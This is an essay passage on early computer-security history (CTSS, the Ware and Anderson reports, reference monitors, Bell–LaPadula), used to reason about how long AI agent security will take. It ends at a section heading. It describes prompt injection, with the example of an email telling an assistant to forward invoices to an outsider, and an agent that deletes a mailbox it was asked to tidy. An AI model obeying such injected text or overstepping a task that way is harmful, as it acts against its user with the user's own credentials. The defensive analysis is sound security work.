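# What the history of early computer security suggests about how long AI agent security will take

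## Shared computers, AI agents and what counts as mature security

Time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once through separate terminals, spread through American universities, companies and military offices in the 1960s. Computer security developed as a field largely in response. Until then, keeping a computer secure had mostly meant guarding the room and vetting the staff. Once strangers shared computers, designers had to make the machines themselves stop one user's programs from getting at another user's data, and they worked on that problem for decades.

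AI agents have posed a related problem since 2022. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools such as a browser, a file system or email. It reads material that strangers wrote, and it can act on its user's accounts. Several groups of security researchers analyse agents with concepts from computer security. This raises the question of whether securing agents will take as long as securing shared computers did.

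### From one job at a time to many users at once

Most large computers of the 1950s worked in batches. A programmer handed a deck of punched cards to operators, who put it in a queue, and the machine ran each job to the end before starting the next. *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011) reports that each job on the IBM 7094 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had complete control of the machine, including all 32,000 or so words of its memory. Batch processing kept expensive computers busy but wasted programmers' time, because getting a program to work usually took several submissions, with a wait of hours after each.

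MIT staff first demonstrated an alternative in November 1961. They reserved about 5,000 words of memory for a supervisor program, which interrupted whatever was running, saved its state and gave the processor to the next user. The turns came round so fast that people at the terminals rarely noticed the other users.

Batch processing had security problems too, but operators could deal with them by hand. Between jobs they could erase sensitive material from the machine, remove the tapes and lock them away. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), the report of a Pentagon task force, gives this as the reason the problem had not been urgent before. The traditional safeguard was to isolate the entire system, which stopped working when terminals were in other buildings. The task force also thought security got harder as users gained more power over the machine.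 Someone who can write programs in any language, and even install new languages, is harder to contain than someone who can only run a few fixed queries.

Time-sharing put different people's programs and data in main memory together. Users sat at their own terminals, "unseen by each other and by a system's operators" (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997). A faulty program could overwrite another user's memory, and a malicious one could read it. Files stayed on the shared disks after their owners had left.

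Security on a shared computer could fail even when no one was spying and the permission checks worked. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer asked the compiler for optional debugging output and named the billing file as its destination. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system opened it and the output overwrote the billing records. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler acting with both the customer's authority and its own, with no way to indicate which it was using for each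 write.

### Rules, trusted parts and grounds for belief

Three ideas from this period recur throughout the history. The US Department of Defense (1985) gave them standard definitions in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book.

Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who may use it and can change that decision. Under mandatory access control, the system compares a label on the information with the person's clearance, and no individual user can override the result. University systems used discretionary control. Military rules for classified documents required both kinds, for a technical reason as well as a bureaucratic one. The technical reason was the Trojan horse, a useful program with hidden functions. It runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, so if that person can share files, the program can too. A mandatory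 rule against copying secret data into an unclassified file blocks the copy regardless of who or what requests it.

The trusted computing base consists of all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security policy to hold. Anything outside it can be faulty or hostile without breaking the policy. Designers therefore want it small, and the Department of Defense warned that confidence in it becomes harder to justify as it contains more code. Tymshare's compiler had in effect become part of the trusted computing base without anyone deciding that it should, because the billing records were safe only if the compiler wrote in the right place.

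Finally, assurance is the grounds for believing that a security feature works. Two systems can have the same password and file-permission features even though engineers tested one for a week and analysed the whole design of the other. The Orange Book graded products on both features and assurance. Operating systems are too complex to test exhaustively, so a system whose makers had added security afterwards belonged in the lower grades, however many features it had.

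### What an AI agent does with a user's email

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. To make an agent, developers add ordinary software, called the runtime, that turns some of the model's output into actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

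Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find the message about Thursday's meeting and accept the invitation. The runtime combines its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into one text, which it passes to the model. The model outputs the name of the mail search tool and the words to search for. The runtime carries out the search and adds the results, including the full text of the emails, to the same text. It then calls the model again on the longer text, and this time the model outputs a request to send a reply. The loop continues until the model marks the task as complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

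The assistant can do this only because the user has given it a password or an access token. The mail server checks only that credential and cannot tell whether the user wanted a message sent, so anything the assistant sends goes out as the user's own mail. Agents with wider duties need more access. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that Pirch and colleagues studied, needs credentials for its user's online services as well as access to local files. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that several widely used coding agents run by default with the full authority of the person whose machine they are on. Approval prompts and restricted environments can narrow an agent's authority but not remove it entirely, because an assistant has to be able to send email in order to answer it.

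Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a stranger might send an email telling any assistant that processes it to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. The sender needs only an email address to write to, not a password or access to the user's computer.

Agent security means preventing an agent from causing unauthorised effects, whether they result from an attack or from the agent's own conduct. If a user asks an assistant to tidy a mailbox and it deletes the mailbox instead, that is a security failure even though no attacker was involved. The Defense Science Board similarly counted accidental disclosure as a threat alongside deliberate penetration.

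### Why compare them, and where the comparison strains

The comparison is worth trying because in both cases one machine handles untrusted material and holds valuable authority. On a time-shared computer, a stranger's program ran beside other people's files, under an operating system with power over all of them. In the email assistant, a stranger's message enters the same running text as the user's request, and the assistant's output can send mail in the user's name. Hardy's compiler is an even closer parallel to the assistant, because it took a file name from one party and acted on it with the authority of another.

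Researchers disagree about which part of an agent corresponds to which part of a computer. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as the untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. On that view, many of the old defenses carry over, since operating systems are designed to restrain untrusted users. Li and colleagues treat the model as the processor and the agent around it as the operating system. This analogy is less reassuring, because the builders of shared computers could at least rely on their processors. Li and colleagues also observe that agents acquired the functions of an operating system in about three years, while operating systems built up their protections over five decades. This comparison doesn't show how long the missing protections will take, because the three-year figure measures only how fast agents gained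 features.

The plainest difference is that a processor executes instructions whose effects the manufacturer can specify, while a language model interprets text. If the hardware compares a memory address with the limits of a user's area, the same address and limits give the same answer every time, whatever text the user's data contains. A language model has no equivalent boundary. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts models with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and a careless program passes it on for execution. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A model processes both instructions and input as text from which it predicts the next piece.

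This directly affects the trusted computing base. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that the base's traditional components behave predictably, whereas in many agents a central component is now the model, which does not. A mechanism that refuses forbidden requests 99 per cent of the time offers limited protection, because an attacker can look for the requests it lets through. Completely separating instructions from data would make agents less useful. Agents learn how to use a tool by reading its documentation, and a user who asks for a summary of one project ticket may want the agent to follow a reference to another.

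The comparison survives this, I think it is fair to say, in a reduced form.

The runtime, the mail server and the credentials are ordinary software, so a check placed there can be as predictable as any in an older operating system. It is still uncertain how much of a user's intention such checks can capture.

### Six milestones

"How long did it take to secure shared computers?" has no single answer, because security arrived in stages. Six milestones separate them:

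1. Someone states the problem publicly, as a weakness of a whole kind of system. Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, did this for remote-access computers with many users. A classified report would not count.
2. Someone states a general design principle, which tells builders what to construct and not merely which hole to patch. For shared computers this was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access.
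3. A working system embodies the principle. A specification or a partial proof is not enough.
4. An authority publishes graded criteria, so that outsiders can rank products by the same standard.
5. A product earns certification at a high grade, meaning one that rests on analysis of the design as well as on testing.
6. Basic protection becomes routine, so that ordinary customers get it without asking.

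In the list above, "certification" has the loose, everyday sense of an official rating for a product. The Orange Book used the word for the assessment of a particular installation, and the Department of Defense insisted that a product's rating did not mean it was approved for use in any particular place.

People who call a technology's security "mature" may mean any of the later milestones. A researcher might be satisfied once somebody has built a system on a sound principle. An agency with secret files wants the high-grade product. Most other people care whether the computer they already own is reasonably safe, and they may see no benefit from the first five milestones.

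High-grade certification and routine protection can develop separately. The Orange Book effectively took its final form in 1983, yet MacKenzie and Pottinger report that in the late 1980s a pioneering university system in Edinburgh still let users log in with a four-letter password, which could be an English word and never had to be changed. Four letters allow fewer than half a million combinations. MacKenzie and Pottinger also describe how the market for secure computers undercut efforts to produce high-assurance systems, so top-grade certification did not lead naturally to protection for everyone. Routine protection can evidently spread without high-grade certificates driving it, as it did against SQL injection. By David C's account, these attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and are now rare on websites because of better defaults and better approaches.

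### One case is not a sample

A single history cannot yield a statistical forecast. Attaching a probability to a date requires knowing how much the time to reach mature security varies between technologies, and one case contains no information about that. The gaps between milestones don't count as independent observations, because they share causes and even people. For example, James Anderson, a computer consultant, sat on the technical panel of the 1970 task force, led the 1972 study that introduced the reference monitor, and appears among the reviewers acknowledged in the Orange Book.

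Adding SQL injection would make two cases, both picked by hand, and David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have as complete a remedy as SQL injection does. The history is more useful for showing what caused the delays. If a delay came from a lack of customers, for example, or from the labour of proving a program correct, we can ask whether agent security faces the same obstacle today.

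## From password leaks to the Ware report, 1961–1970

The Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which MIT first demonstrated in November 1961, may have been the first system to identify people by user name and password. Dick Mills, who helped run it, believed so. CTSS kept everyone's passwords as readable text in a single file, whose contents leaked repeatedly over the next few years.

### Five ways to lose a password file

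Allan Scherr, a doctoral student, needed many hours of computer time for his simulations but was allowed about four hours a semester. His research involved measuring the system's performance, which gave him access to the operating system's code. He added an instruction that reset his recorded usage to zero whenever he approached the limit. This worked until the staff removed his measurement programs and withdrew his right to change the system.

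Scherr then noticed that a user could have a file printed by submitting a punched card with an account number and the file's name. He submitted a card for the password file late one Friday and took the printout from the cabinet for finished jobs early the next morning. He gave a copy to J. C. R. Licklider, an official at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), who used it to log in as the laboratory's director and leave taunting messages. Scherr dates this to the spring of 1962 in the recollections that Walden and Van Vleck gathered. That may be too early, because the laboratory in the story, Project MAC, wasn't funded until 1963.

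A later leak involved no intruder. In his 1991 lecture *On Building Systems That Will Fail*, Corbató, who led the CTSS team, describes an afternoon when everyone who logged in received the entire password file instead of the usual message of the day. The staff shut the system down after 15 or 20 minutes and spent the next twelve hours changing passwords. Tom Van Vleck, who helped change them, dates the event to 1966. Other sources, noted in a history of password storage by the security software project Openwall, date it anywhere from the early 1960s to 1965.

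In *Case Studies of Protection System Failures*, a memo for MIT students, Saltzer (1975) explains what went wrong. An administrator was updating the list of users and passwords with the standard text editor, which created an unprotected working copy in the current directory under a name the editor assigned. At another terminal, an operator was using the same editor in the same directory to change the message of the day. Both sessions used the same temporary file, so the password list ended up in the message.

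The editor was safe at first, because CTSS let only one person at a time work in a directory. By the mid-1960s about a dozen system programmers needed to use the system's own directory, and they persuaded Corbató to make an exception, promising to be careful. They overlooked that the editor depended on the rule. A reviewer who looked at only the editor or only the exception could easily have missed the problem.

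Saltzer collected other ways people had obtained the same passwords. CTSS gave programs extra memory without erasing the previous program's data, so one user ran a program around midnight, when the administrator's job updated the password file, and searched the data left in memory. A student found an old printout of the list in a wastebasket. Another user noticed that the system gave out a number to mark a user's place in a file directory, guessed that it was a disk address, and replaced it with zero, which revealed the locations of key system files and, through them, the passwords.

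Each of these holes has a fairly obvious repair. The staff could erase memory before reassigning it, shred the printouts, keep the directory number out of users' reach and give every temporary file a different name. But none of these repairs would have closed any of the other holes. This is the weakness of penetrate and patch, the practice of finding flaws by attack and repairing them one at a time. Saltzer mentions a large operating system whose programmers had put critical data where users could alter it. Despite many attempts to repair it, the system never reached an acceptable level of protection.

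Van Vleck credits the login leak with prompting one broader remedy, the idea of one-way encryption. The system stores only a scrambled form of each password, then scrambles whatever a user types and compares the two. This makes a stolen password file much less useful. But on one system in Saltzer's collection, testers worked out how to reverse the scrambling method. Their reversal failed at first because an error in a mathematical routine made the system scramble passwords incorrectly. The incorrect version was also reversible, and the testers got in. Correcting the routine would have locked out every user, since the stored passwords would no longer have matched.

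### The problem becomes public

In April 1967, Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Pentagon, chaired a session on security and privacy at the Spring Joint Computer Conference in Atlantic City. He introduced it by going through how each part of a typical shared computer might leak information.

Ware began with the central machine and the people around it. The circuits that confined a program to its own memory could fail. An operator could load a doctored operating system, and a maintenance engineer could rewire the machine to bypass its protections while seeming to work normally. Outside the computer room, spies could tap the lines or pick up electromagnetic radiation from the equipment, and a switching centre might connect the computer to the wrong person. Someone could attach a recorder to a terminal. An ingenious user might learn enough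 about the operating system to alter it unnoticed and create a private way in.

Ware offered no evidence that spies had tried any of this. He asked the audience to assume that the problem existed "at least in principle if not in fact", and he left each installation to decide which threats were serious. He also expected civilian buyers to accept much less protection than the military. Federal rules specified how to protect classified documents, but a company would pay only for defenses against the threats it saw, in proportion to the value of its information.

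The next speaker was Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA). MacKenzie and Pottinger report that he started from the premise that user programs "must be considered to be hostile". University systems mainly tried to stop programs from damaging one another by accident, so they only needed to block writing outside a program's own area of memory. But a spy's program only needs to read, and Peters pointed out that several products on the market blocked illegal writes but not illegal reads. He wanted the computer to detect and stop both.

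He made three points about how to build such a system:

- The operating system, then often called the monitor, is the overall guard. It has to protect the system against its operators as well as against people at remote terminals.
- An appropriate authority has to approve the monitor, which means its builders must be able to demonstrate that it is secure. In the armed services the authority would be a security officer and in business the management. "Who can tell who is in charge in a university?" Peters added.
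- The monitor should contain little critical code. Only a few well-tested units should be able to reach all of memory, and the code that takes over when a user's program is interrupted must be free of errors for every possible input and timing.

If programs are hostile, the monitor has to work every time, and an authority can be confident of that only if it has little code to examine. Peters's argument already contained much of the later idea of a trusted computing base. He thought a properly designed monitor would probably cost no more than 10 per cent above a minimally acceptable one, but he had only sketched how to design it, so the estimate had little basis.

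The first of the six milestones, a public statement of the problem, came about five and a half years after the first demonstration of CTSS.

### What insiders already knew

Ware and Peters had been discussing the subject for some time before the conference, and RAND staff had tested the defenses of early time-sharing systems for the government. Misa (2016), in *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA (1958-1970)*, traces part of their knowledge to two systems that the usual histories had overlooked: RYE at the NSA, and the Q-32 system at the System Development Corporation (SDC), a RAND spin-off. According to extracts compiled by the VIP Club (2015), the NSA bought a Univac 490 in 1963 that could serve thirty remote stations at once, and its staff wrote the RYE software.

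Yost (2016), in *Computer Security, Part 2*, summarises Misa's conclusion that the classified community first confronted the problem of multilevel security on these systems. The problem arises when one system holds data of several classifications and its users have different clearances. The experience then informed what Ware and Peters told the conference. The later Pentagon report provides supporting evidence for RYE, as it drew on a 1968 document about the system's security procedures and on consultation with an NSA representative for the system.

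The lesson from Q-32 was probably more negative. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls using it as a trainee at SDC in 1965. It served up to 24 people, and its hardware had neither protected memory nor instructions reserved for the operating system. Large programs could start only when there was enough continuous free space on a storage drum, so Schaefer and some colleagues wrote a small program that took over the operating system, moved other people's programs around on the drum and altered the system's tables to make room for their own programs. The whole system crashed when this small program failed to finish within a single turn on the processor, about a third of a second.

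The staff responded with passwords, activity logs and programs that watched for misbehaviour, but users found ways to shut down or replace the monitoring programs. Any program could reach any part of memory, so the staff had nowhere to put a defense that users couldn't tamper with. Ordinary users went to these lengths to get their work done faster. As far as Schaefer knew, nobody spied on or maliciously damaged another user's data. All SDC employees held clearances, and his laboratory did not think it had a security problem.

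A count that starts in April 1967 therefore leaves out several years of experience, some of it classified. Builders of university and commercial systems could not easily learn from RYE.

### The task force and its rules

The Pentagon also grew more concerned that year, as government installations bought more and more shared computers. Then a large defense contractor proposed to sell commercial customers time on an IBM mainframe that it was using for a classified aircraft project, and the Department of Defense realised it had no policy for this. In June 1967 a Pentagon official asked ARPA to set up a study of hardware and software safeguards. By October a task force was operating under the Defense Science Board, with Ware as chairman.

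Its members came from most of the organizations with relevant experience, including the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency, ARPA, RAND, SDC, IBM and Lockheed. Saltzer sat on the technical panel. The group delivered its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, in February 1970, and people soon called it the Ware report.

The Defense Science Board task force's main finding was that existing technology could make a computer system acceptably secure in a closed environment but not in an open one. In a closed environment, every user has a clearance, the terminals are in guarded rooms and the communication lines are protected. An open environment includes users without clearances, at unguarded terminals on unprotected lines. The task force advised against putting classified information in an open environment unless the owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure. It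 also expected little help from ordinary commercial operating systems, whose designers had not included security controls.

In their covering memo, the task force's members wrote that the Pentagon's own security directives prohibited shared systems of this kind, so nobody could gain the experience needed to make them safe. They asked for an immediate change in policy as a first step. They also wanted a technical body to certify systems, and warned that the Pentagon would find it hard to create one quickly.

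For access control, the task force adapted the rules for paper documents. The system would keep a catalogue of labels, or "flags", for users, terminals, files and jobs. The labels ran from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret, with separate compartments for subjects such as nuclear weapons. The basic rule was "no read up". Someone with a secret clearance, at a suitable terminal, could read files labelled secret or lower, but not top-secret ones.

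This rule was harder to apply to computers than to paper, because programs create new information. A weapon's range might be more sensitive than the data used to calculate it. The task force therefore wanted the system to change a job's label automatically as the job used more sensitive files. This labeling still had to rely on an operating system too large to test exhaustively.

The group classified its Defense Science Board report Confidential even though, by its own account, the contents were available in any well-stocked technical library. The members worried that readers would take a document by so many government employees as official policy. ARPA did not clear the report for public release until October 1975. Ware later put the delay at nine years, counting to RAND's republication in 1979. Most computer designers therefore had no access to the most thorough analysis of the problem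 for at least five years.

### ADEPT-50 and a missing solution

While the task force was meeting, SDC was building ADEPT-50, a system that already used labels. It grew out of a 1966 ARPA contract and ran on an IBM System/360 Model 50. Weissman's *Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System* expressed the system's access rules in set theory, treating users, terminals, programs and files as sets. The computer could decide on a request quickly because it only had to test membership or find what two sets had in common.

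To stop secrets from leaking into files with lower labels, the system labelled new files by a "high-water mark". A new file took the highest classification of anything its author had opened during the session, and only people with access to all of those opened files could read it. Suppose Smith opened a secret file shared with Jones and then a top-secret file shared with Lee. Anything Smith wrote afterwards would be top secret, and neither Jones nor Lee could open it. The rule kept colleagues from sharing even ordinary work. Schaefer, who travelled regularly to the Pentagon to help the system's users, remembers how much this confused and frustrated them.

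In 1969 a review sponsored by the Air Force concluded that ADEPT-50's risks and limitations were too great and recommended looking at other research systems or commercial products. Lipner reports in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that several projects then dropped plans to use the system, and that SDC eventually stopped developing it. Existing installations evidently kept running it, since Schaefer recalls it being in use well into the 1970s.

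The decision left the Air Force with the same needs and no candidate system to meet them. Its Military Airlift Command, for example, ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service whose aircraft occasionally flew secret missions. By 1970 it wanted to process classified and unclassified information on one mainframe while uncleared users were logged in. The Ware report had ruled out this open environment.

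Roger Schell, the Air Force major who took up the problem in 1971, thought the task force had only described it. "They offer almost nothing by way of solutions," he complained of Ware's panel, in an interview that MacKenzie and Pottinger quote. This was a little harsh, because, as Ware pointed out in a retrospective that RAND published in 1987, an appendix gave the complete logical rules for access under the military's classification system. But those rules only determine which requests a computer should grant. Schell needed to know how to build an operating system that a hostile program could not bypass, so in February 1972 he commissioned a new study of that question under James Anderson.

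## The Anderson report and the reference monitor, 1972–1976

Roger Schell worked for the Electronic Systems Division, the part of the Air Force that developed its new computer systems. Lipner recalls that Schell's commanding officer wanted expert opinion behind whatever the division proposed, so Schell recruited a panel. Edward Glaser, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, chaired it, and James Anderson, whose firm held the contract, was the deputy. Lipner was a member, as were Clark Weissman, who had worked on ADEPT-50, and two NSA employees, whose presence would suggest that the intelligence agencies approved. The panel met six times and reported in October 1972.

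### A hundred million dollars a year

Officers from ten Air Force commands told the panel how they used computers and what they planned. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports that seven of the ten commands wanted multilevel systems that people could use from terminals. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon, for example, wanted programmers with secret clearances to build models that analysts would run on top-secret data. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) reports that two commands estimated that less than 1 per cent of their data was classified, yet they would have to protect the whole system because of it.

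The panel thought existing machines could serve people with different clearances if the users could only send fixed queries and cleared staff had written the software. No existing machine was safe once those users could write their own programs.

Commands therefore bought separate computers for separate classifications, ran classified jobs at night with the terminals disconnected, or paid to clear everyone to the highest level on the machine. The panel estimated that these workarounds cost the Air Force about $100 million a year. It added $5 million for guarding the premises to an annual bill of $342 million for computing staff and equipment, and assumed that the workarounds made an average system 40 per cent more expensive. On that assumption, they account for $99 million of the $347 million total. (The panel's footnote treats the 40 per cent as a share of the total, which would come to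 $139 million.) The $100 million is a rough figure, because the increase ranged from 10 per cent to more than 100 per cent on individual systems and the average was the panel's own judgement.

The panel proposed to spend $8 million over six years on a prototype of a secure system. Construction would cost $7 million, while the mathematical model and the design of the system's core would cost only $650,000. Adding secure terminals and similar equipment, interim measures for existing systems, and longer-term research would have brought the total to nearly $30 million. IBM had recently announced that it would spend $40 million on computer security over five years.

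### The case against penetrate and patch

The panel rejected the cheaper course of keeping the existing systems, hiring a tiger team to break into them, and repairing whatever flaws the team found. Tiger teams had attacked both standard commercial systems and ones their owners had specially strengthened, and "none of the known tiger team efforts has failed to date". The panel estimated what an owner would have to spend on each possible response, and what an attacker would then have to spend to get in.

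| Response | Cost to the owner, per system | Cost to a malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign and rebuild | $10 million | "blocked" |

On these figures, half a million dollars of repairs adds $5,000 to the attacker's costs. The estimates came from people who favoured the redesign, and "blocked" was untested because nobody had yet built such a system. But the panel had evidence from a real case for the row on repairs. After a successful attack on one large system, its user and its manufacturer spent 10 to 15 person-years making and testing more than 250 changes. A second attack, on the repaired system, took less than one person-week. The repairs had taken at least 500 times as much labour as the second attack.

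Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, describes several attacks he took part in. On an IBM 370 computer that held confidential information about Air Force purchasing, the team could print everyone's passwords by asking for the password file by name. GCOS, an operating system that the Pentagon used for secret work, copied part of its password list into main memory whenever someone logged in, and left the copy where a user could print it. An intelligence organization put substantial effort into fixing GCOS, but the team got around the fixes and could also reach classified information on other computers in the same network. The team also broke the security of Multics, the successor to CTSS and the best-designed system it had met.

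Schell gave several reasons why repairs never seemed to remove every security hole. New attackers tended to find holes that earlier ones had missed. The holes came from oversights in a difficult design, so the people repairing them were likely to make more. Attackers could practice on a similar computer of their own. And a team looking for accidental flaws would probably miss a trap door, a way in that someone has deliberately hidden in the software, because it does nothing until its author uses it.

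The panel also thought that owners could learn little from a failed attack, because it showed only that one team, with the skill and time it had, found nothing. Testing every possible program would show whether a system was secure, but Schell reckoned that the sun would burn out before the test finished. He thought the greater danger would come when systems became good enough to survive a tiger team, because their owners could then plausibly call them secure.

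This reasoning is most convincing for the enemy the panel had in mind, a hostile state that could keep trying for years and needed only one hole. A modest rise in the attacker's costs may be enough for a company that wants theft to cost more than the goods are worth. In 1967, Ware already expected civilian buyers to think this way.

### One request, three requirements

The panel's alternative came from Schell, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel pictured the list as a table. Each row belongs to a subject, meaning a user or a program, and each column to an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet shows what that subject may do to that object. The monitor has to meet three requirements:

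- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it on every access.
- It is small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

Suppose a clerk with a confidential clearance runs a program that tries to read tomorrow's flight schedule, which is classified secret. A sound monitor checks the table, finds no permission and blocks the read.

If the clerk's program can tamper with the monitor, it can write the missing permission into the table and request the schedule again. The monitor then checks the table as usual and grants access. If the system does not always invoke the monitor, the program can print the schedule without changing the table, by calling a printing routine that reads files without any check. If the monitor is too large to analyse, it may still refuse the clerk's request, but nobody can rule out that some unusual combination of circumstances would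 make its several hundred thousand instructions produce the wrong answer. Such a monitor might be perfectly secure, but its owner would have no good reason to believe it was. In the terms the Orange Book later used, it would lack assurance.

GCOS failed on all three counts. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. To read or write a file, however, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system could not serve as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely and the successful attacks had shown that it did not protect itself adequately. The panel thought every other commercial system was open to similar criticism.

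A reference monitor handles only part of security. It relies on the system to identify each user, on guards to protect the equipment, and on the hardware to work. It also does not determine which permissions the table should contain.

Saltzer, who had collected the stories of leaked passwords, published a broader set of design principles with Michael Schroeder in 1975. Pfleeger lists ten in *Computer Security from the Trojan Wars to the Present*. Two overlap with the panel's requirements: complete mediation (checking every access) and economy of mechanism (keeping the protective machinery simple). Least privilege means that each program gets only the access its job requires. Tymshare's compiler broke this rule because it could write to the billing file, which it did not need to do to translate a customer's program. Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses a request unless someone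 has explicitly allowed it. Open design means that security does not depend on keeping the design secret, and psychological acceptability means that the protections are easy enough for people to use properly. The others are separation of privilege (requiring two keys instead of one), least common mechanism (limiting the machinery that users share), work factor (making attacks take a lot of effort), and the recording of break-ins. Writers on AI agents still use these principles.

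### A kernel of 1,000 instructions

A security kernel is the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor inside an operating system, although the panel used the term for the software alone. Designers had usually added security controls to a finished operating system. Schell wanted them to put the controls into a small inner system that dealt directly with the hardware. The rest of the operating system, and every user's program, would have to call the kernel's subroutines to get at any data. If the kernel was correct, mistakes and trap doors in the other software would not matter for security. A small team could also write the kernel in a guarded room, and it would be easier to keep a spy out of that team than out of a manufacturer's whole programming staff.

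The MITRE Corporation, a research organization that advised the Air Force, built a kernel for the PDP-11/45, a commercial minicomputer from the Digital Equipment Corporation. The kernel was running in 1974 and had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. The machine translated programs' memory addresses in hardware, which made it much easier to keep programs from bypassing or altering the kernel.

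MITRE verified the underlying model mathematically but relied mainly on careful engineering and testing to check that the code matched the model. A tiger team tried to penetrate the kernel and failed. Schell mentions this only in passing, which is consistent with his view of such tests.

The second of the six milestones, a general design principle, came with the panel's report, five and a half years after Ware's conference session. The third, a working system that embodied the principle, took only about two more years. But this system was a laboratory prototype that MITRE had not designed for speed or efficiency, and no Air Force command could buy one for its users.

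### The Bell–LaPadula model

A kernel enforces whatever rules its designers choose, so the designers needed an exact definition of a secure system. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE developed one between 1972 and 1976. Their first report, *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), used ideas from general systems theory to describe a computer as a set of abstract states.

Subjects in the model are users and the programs that run on their behalf. Objects are files and other things that hold information. Every subject and object has a level, which combines a classification, such as secret, with a set of compartments, such as nuclear weapons. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. For example, neither level dominates if one is secret with the nuclear weapons compartment and the other is top secret without it.

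Write L(x) for the level of x, and ≥ for "dominates". A state of the system is secure if it satisfies three conditions:

1. A subject s can read an object o only if L(s) ≥ L(o). This is "no read up", the rule that Ware's task force had taken over from paper documents.
2. If a subject can read an object a and at the same time alter an object b, then L(b) ≥ L(a). Bell and LaPadula called this the *-property, pronounced "star property". Its usual name is "no write down".
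3. The table of permissions also allows the access. This is discretionary control, within the limits that the other two rules set.

The rules for paper documents had not needed to ban "writing down" to a lower classification, because the military trusted a cleared officer not to copy secrets into an unclassified memo. It did not have the same reason to trust every program the officer ran, since a program could be a Trojan horse. Daniel Edwards, one of the NSA's members on the Anderson panel, had coined that term.

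Suppose a colonel with a secret clearance has a secret file called PLAN. A clerk with no clearance writes a program that tidies documents and gives the colonel a copy. The clerk also creates an unclassified file called NOTES and gives the colonel permission to write in it. When the colonel runs the program on PLAN, it tidies the document and quietly copies the text into NOTES.

If "no read up" is the only mandatory rule, every step is allowed. The program runs with the colonel's clearance, so it may read PLAN. It may also write in NOTES, because the rule does not cover writing and the clerk has already arranged permission. Later the clerk opens NOTES, which is unclassified. The plan has reached someone with no clearance, although nobody has read a file above their own level.

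The *-property blocks the copy. The program has PLAN open for reading when it tries to alter NOTES, and the kernel denies the request because NOTES's label, unclassified, does not dominate PLAN's label, secret. The program could copy the text into another secret file, but the clerk could not read that file. In both cases, the kernel only has to compare the two files' labels.

These rules protect only against disclosure. They allow an uncleared program to add text to a secret file, because that moves information upward, even though the text could be false.

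### The Basic Security Theorem and System Z

In Bell and LaPadula's notation, a system S(R, D, W, z₀) consists of the requests R that subjects can make, the decisions D on those requests, the rules W for changing state, and a starting state z₀. By the Basic Security Theorem, the system is secure if and only if z₀ is secure and every action under W preserves the three conditions.

Bell and LaPadula called security "inductive", in the mathematical sense. If the starting state is secure, and no permitted step leads from a secure state to an insecure one, then every state the system reaches is secure. The kernel therefore has to consider only the state that a request would produce, and can ignore earlier requests. Designers with 20 subroutines can examine each subroutine once, without working through every order in which programs might call them. Schell told Air Force readers in 1979 that a kernel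 design following the model was "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never imagined.

In 1985, John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory attacked this use of the theorem in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, pointing out that one can prove the same theorem for systems that are obviously insecure. His example was System Z, which answers any request by lowering every subject and object to the lowest level. If an uncleared clerk asks for PLAN, the system relabels everything as unclassified, and the clerk reads the file. This breaks neither rule, because everything is now on the same level. The starting state was secure and so is each state after it, so System Z counts as secure under the theorem.

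One reply is that labels are not supposed to change while a system is in use, a condition known as tranquility, which System Z violates. MacKenzie and Pottinger call the matter controversial and leave it unsettled. McLean seems to be right about the theorem. If it holds for System Z, it cannot by itself be a reason to trust a system, and the rules for changing labels need a separate justification. McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, went further and argued that any definition of a secure system is inadequate if it considers only whether each state is secure. McLean's criticism is much less damaging to a kernel that keeps its labels fixed. But information does not stay secret forever, so someone eventually has to be able to lower a label.

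### Print queues and hidden signals

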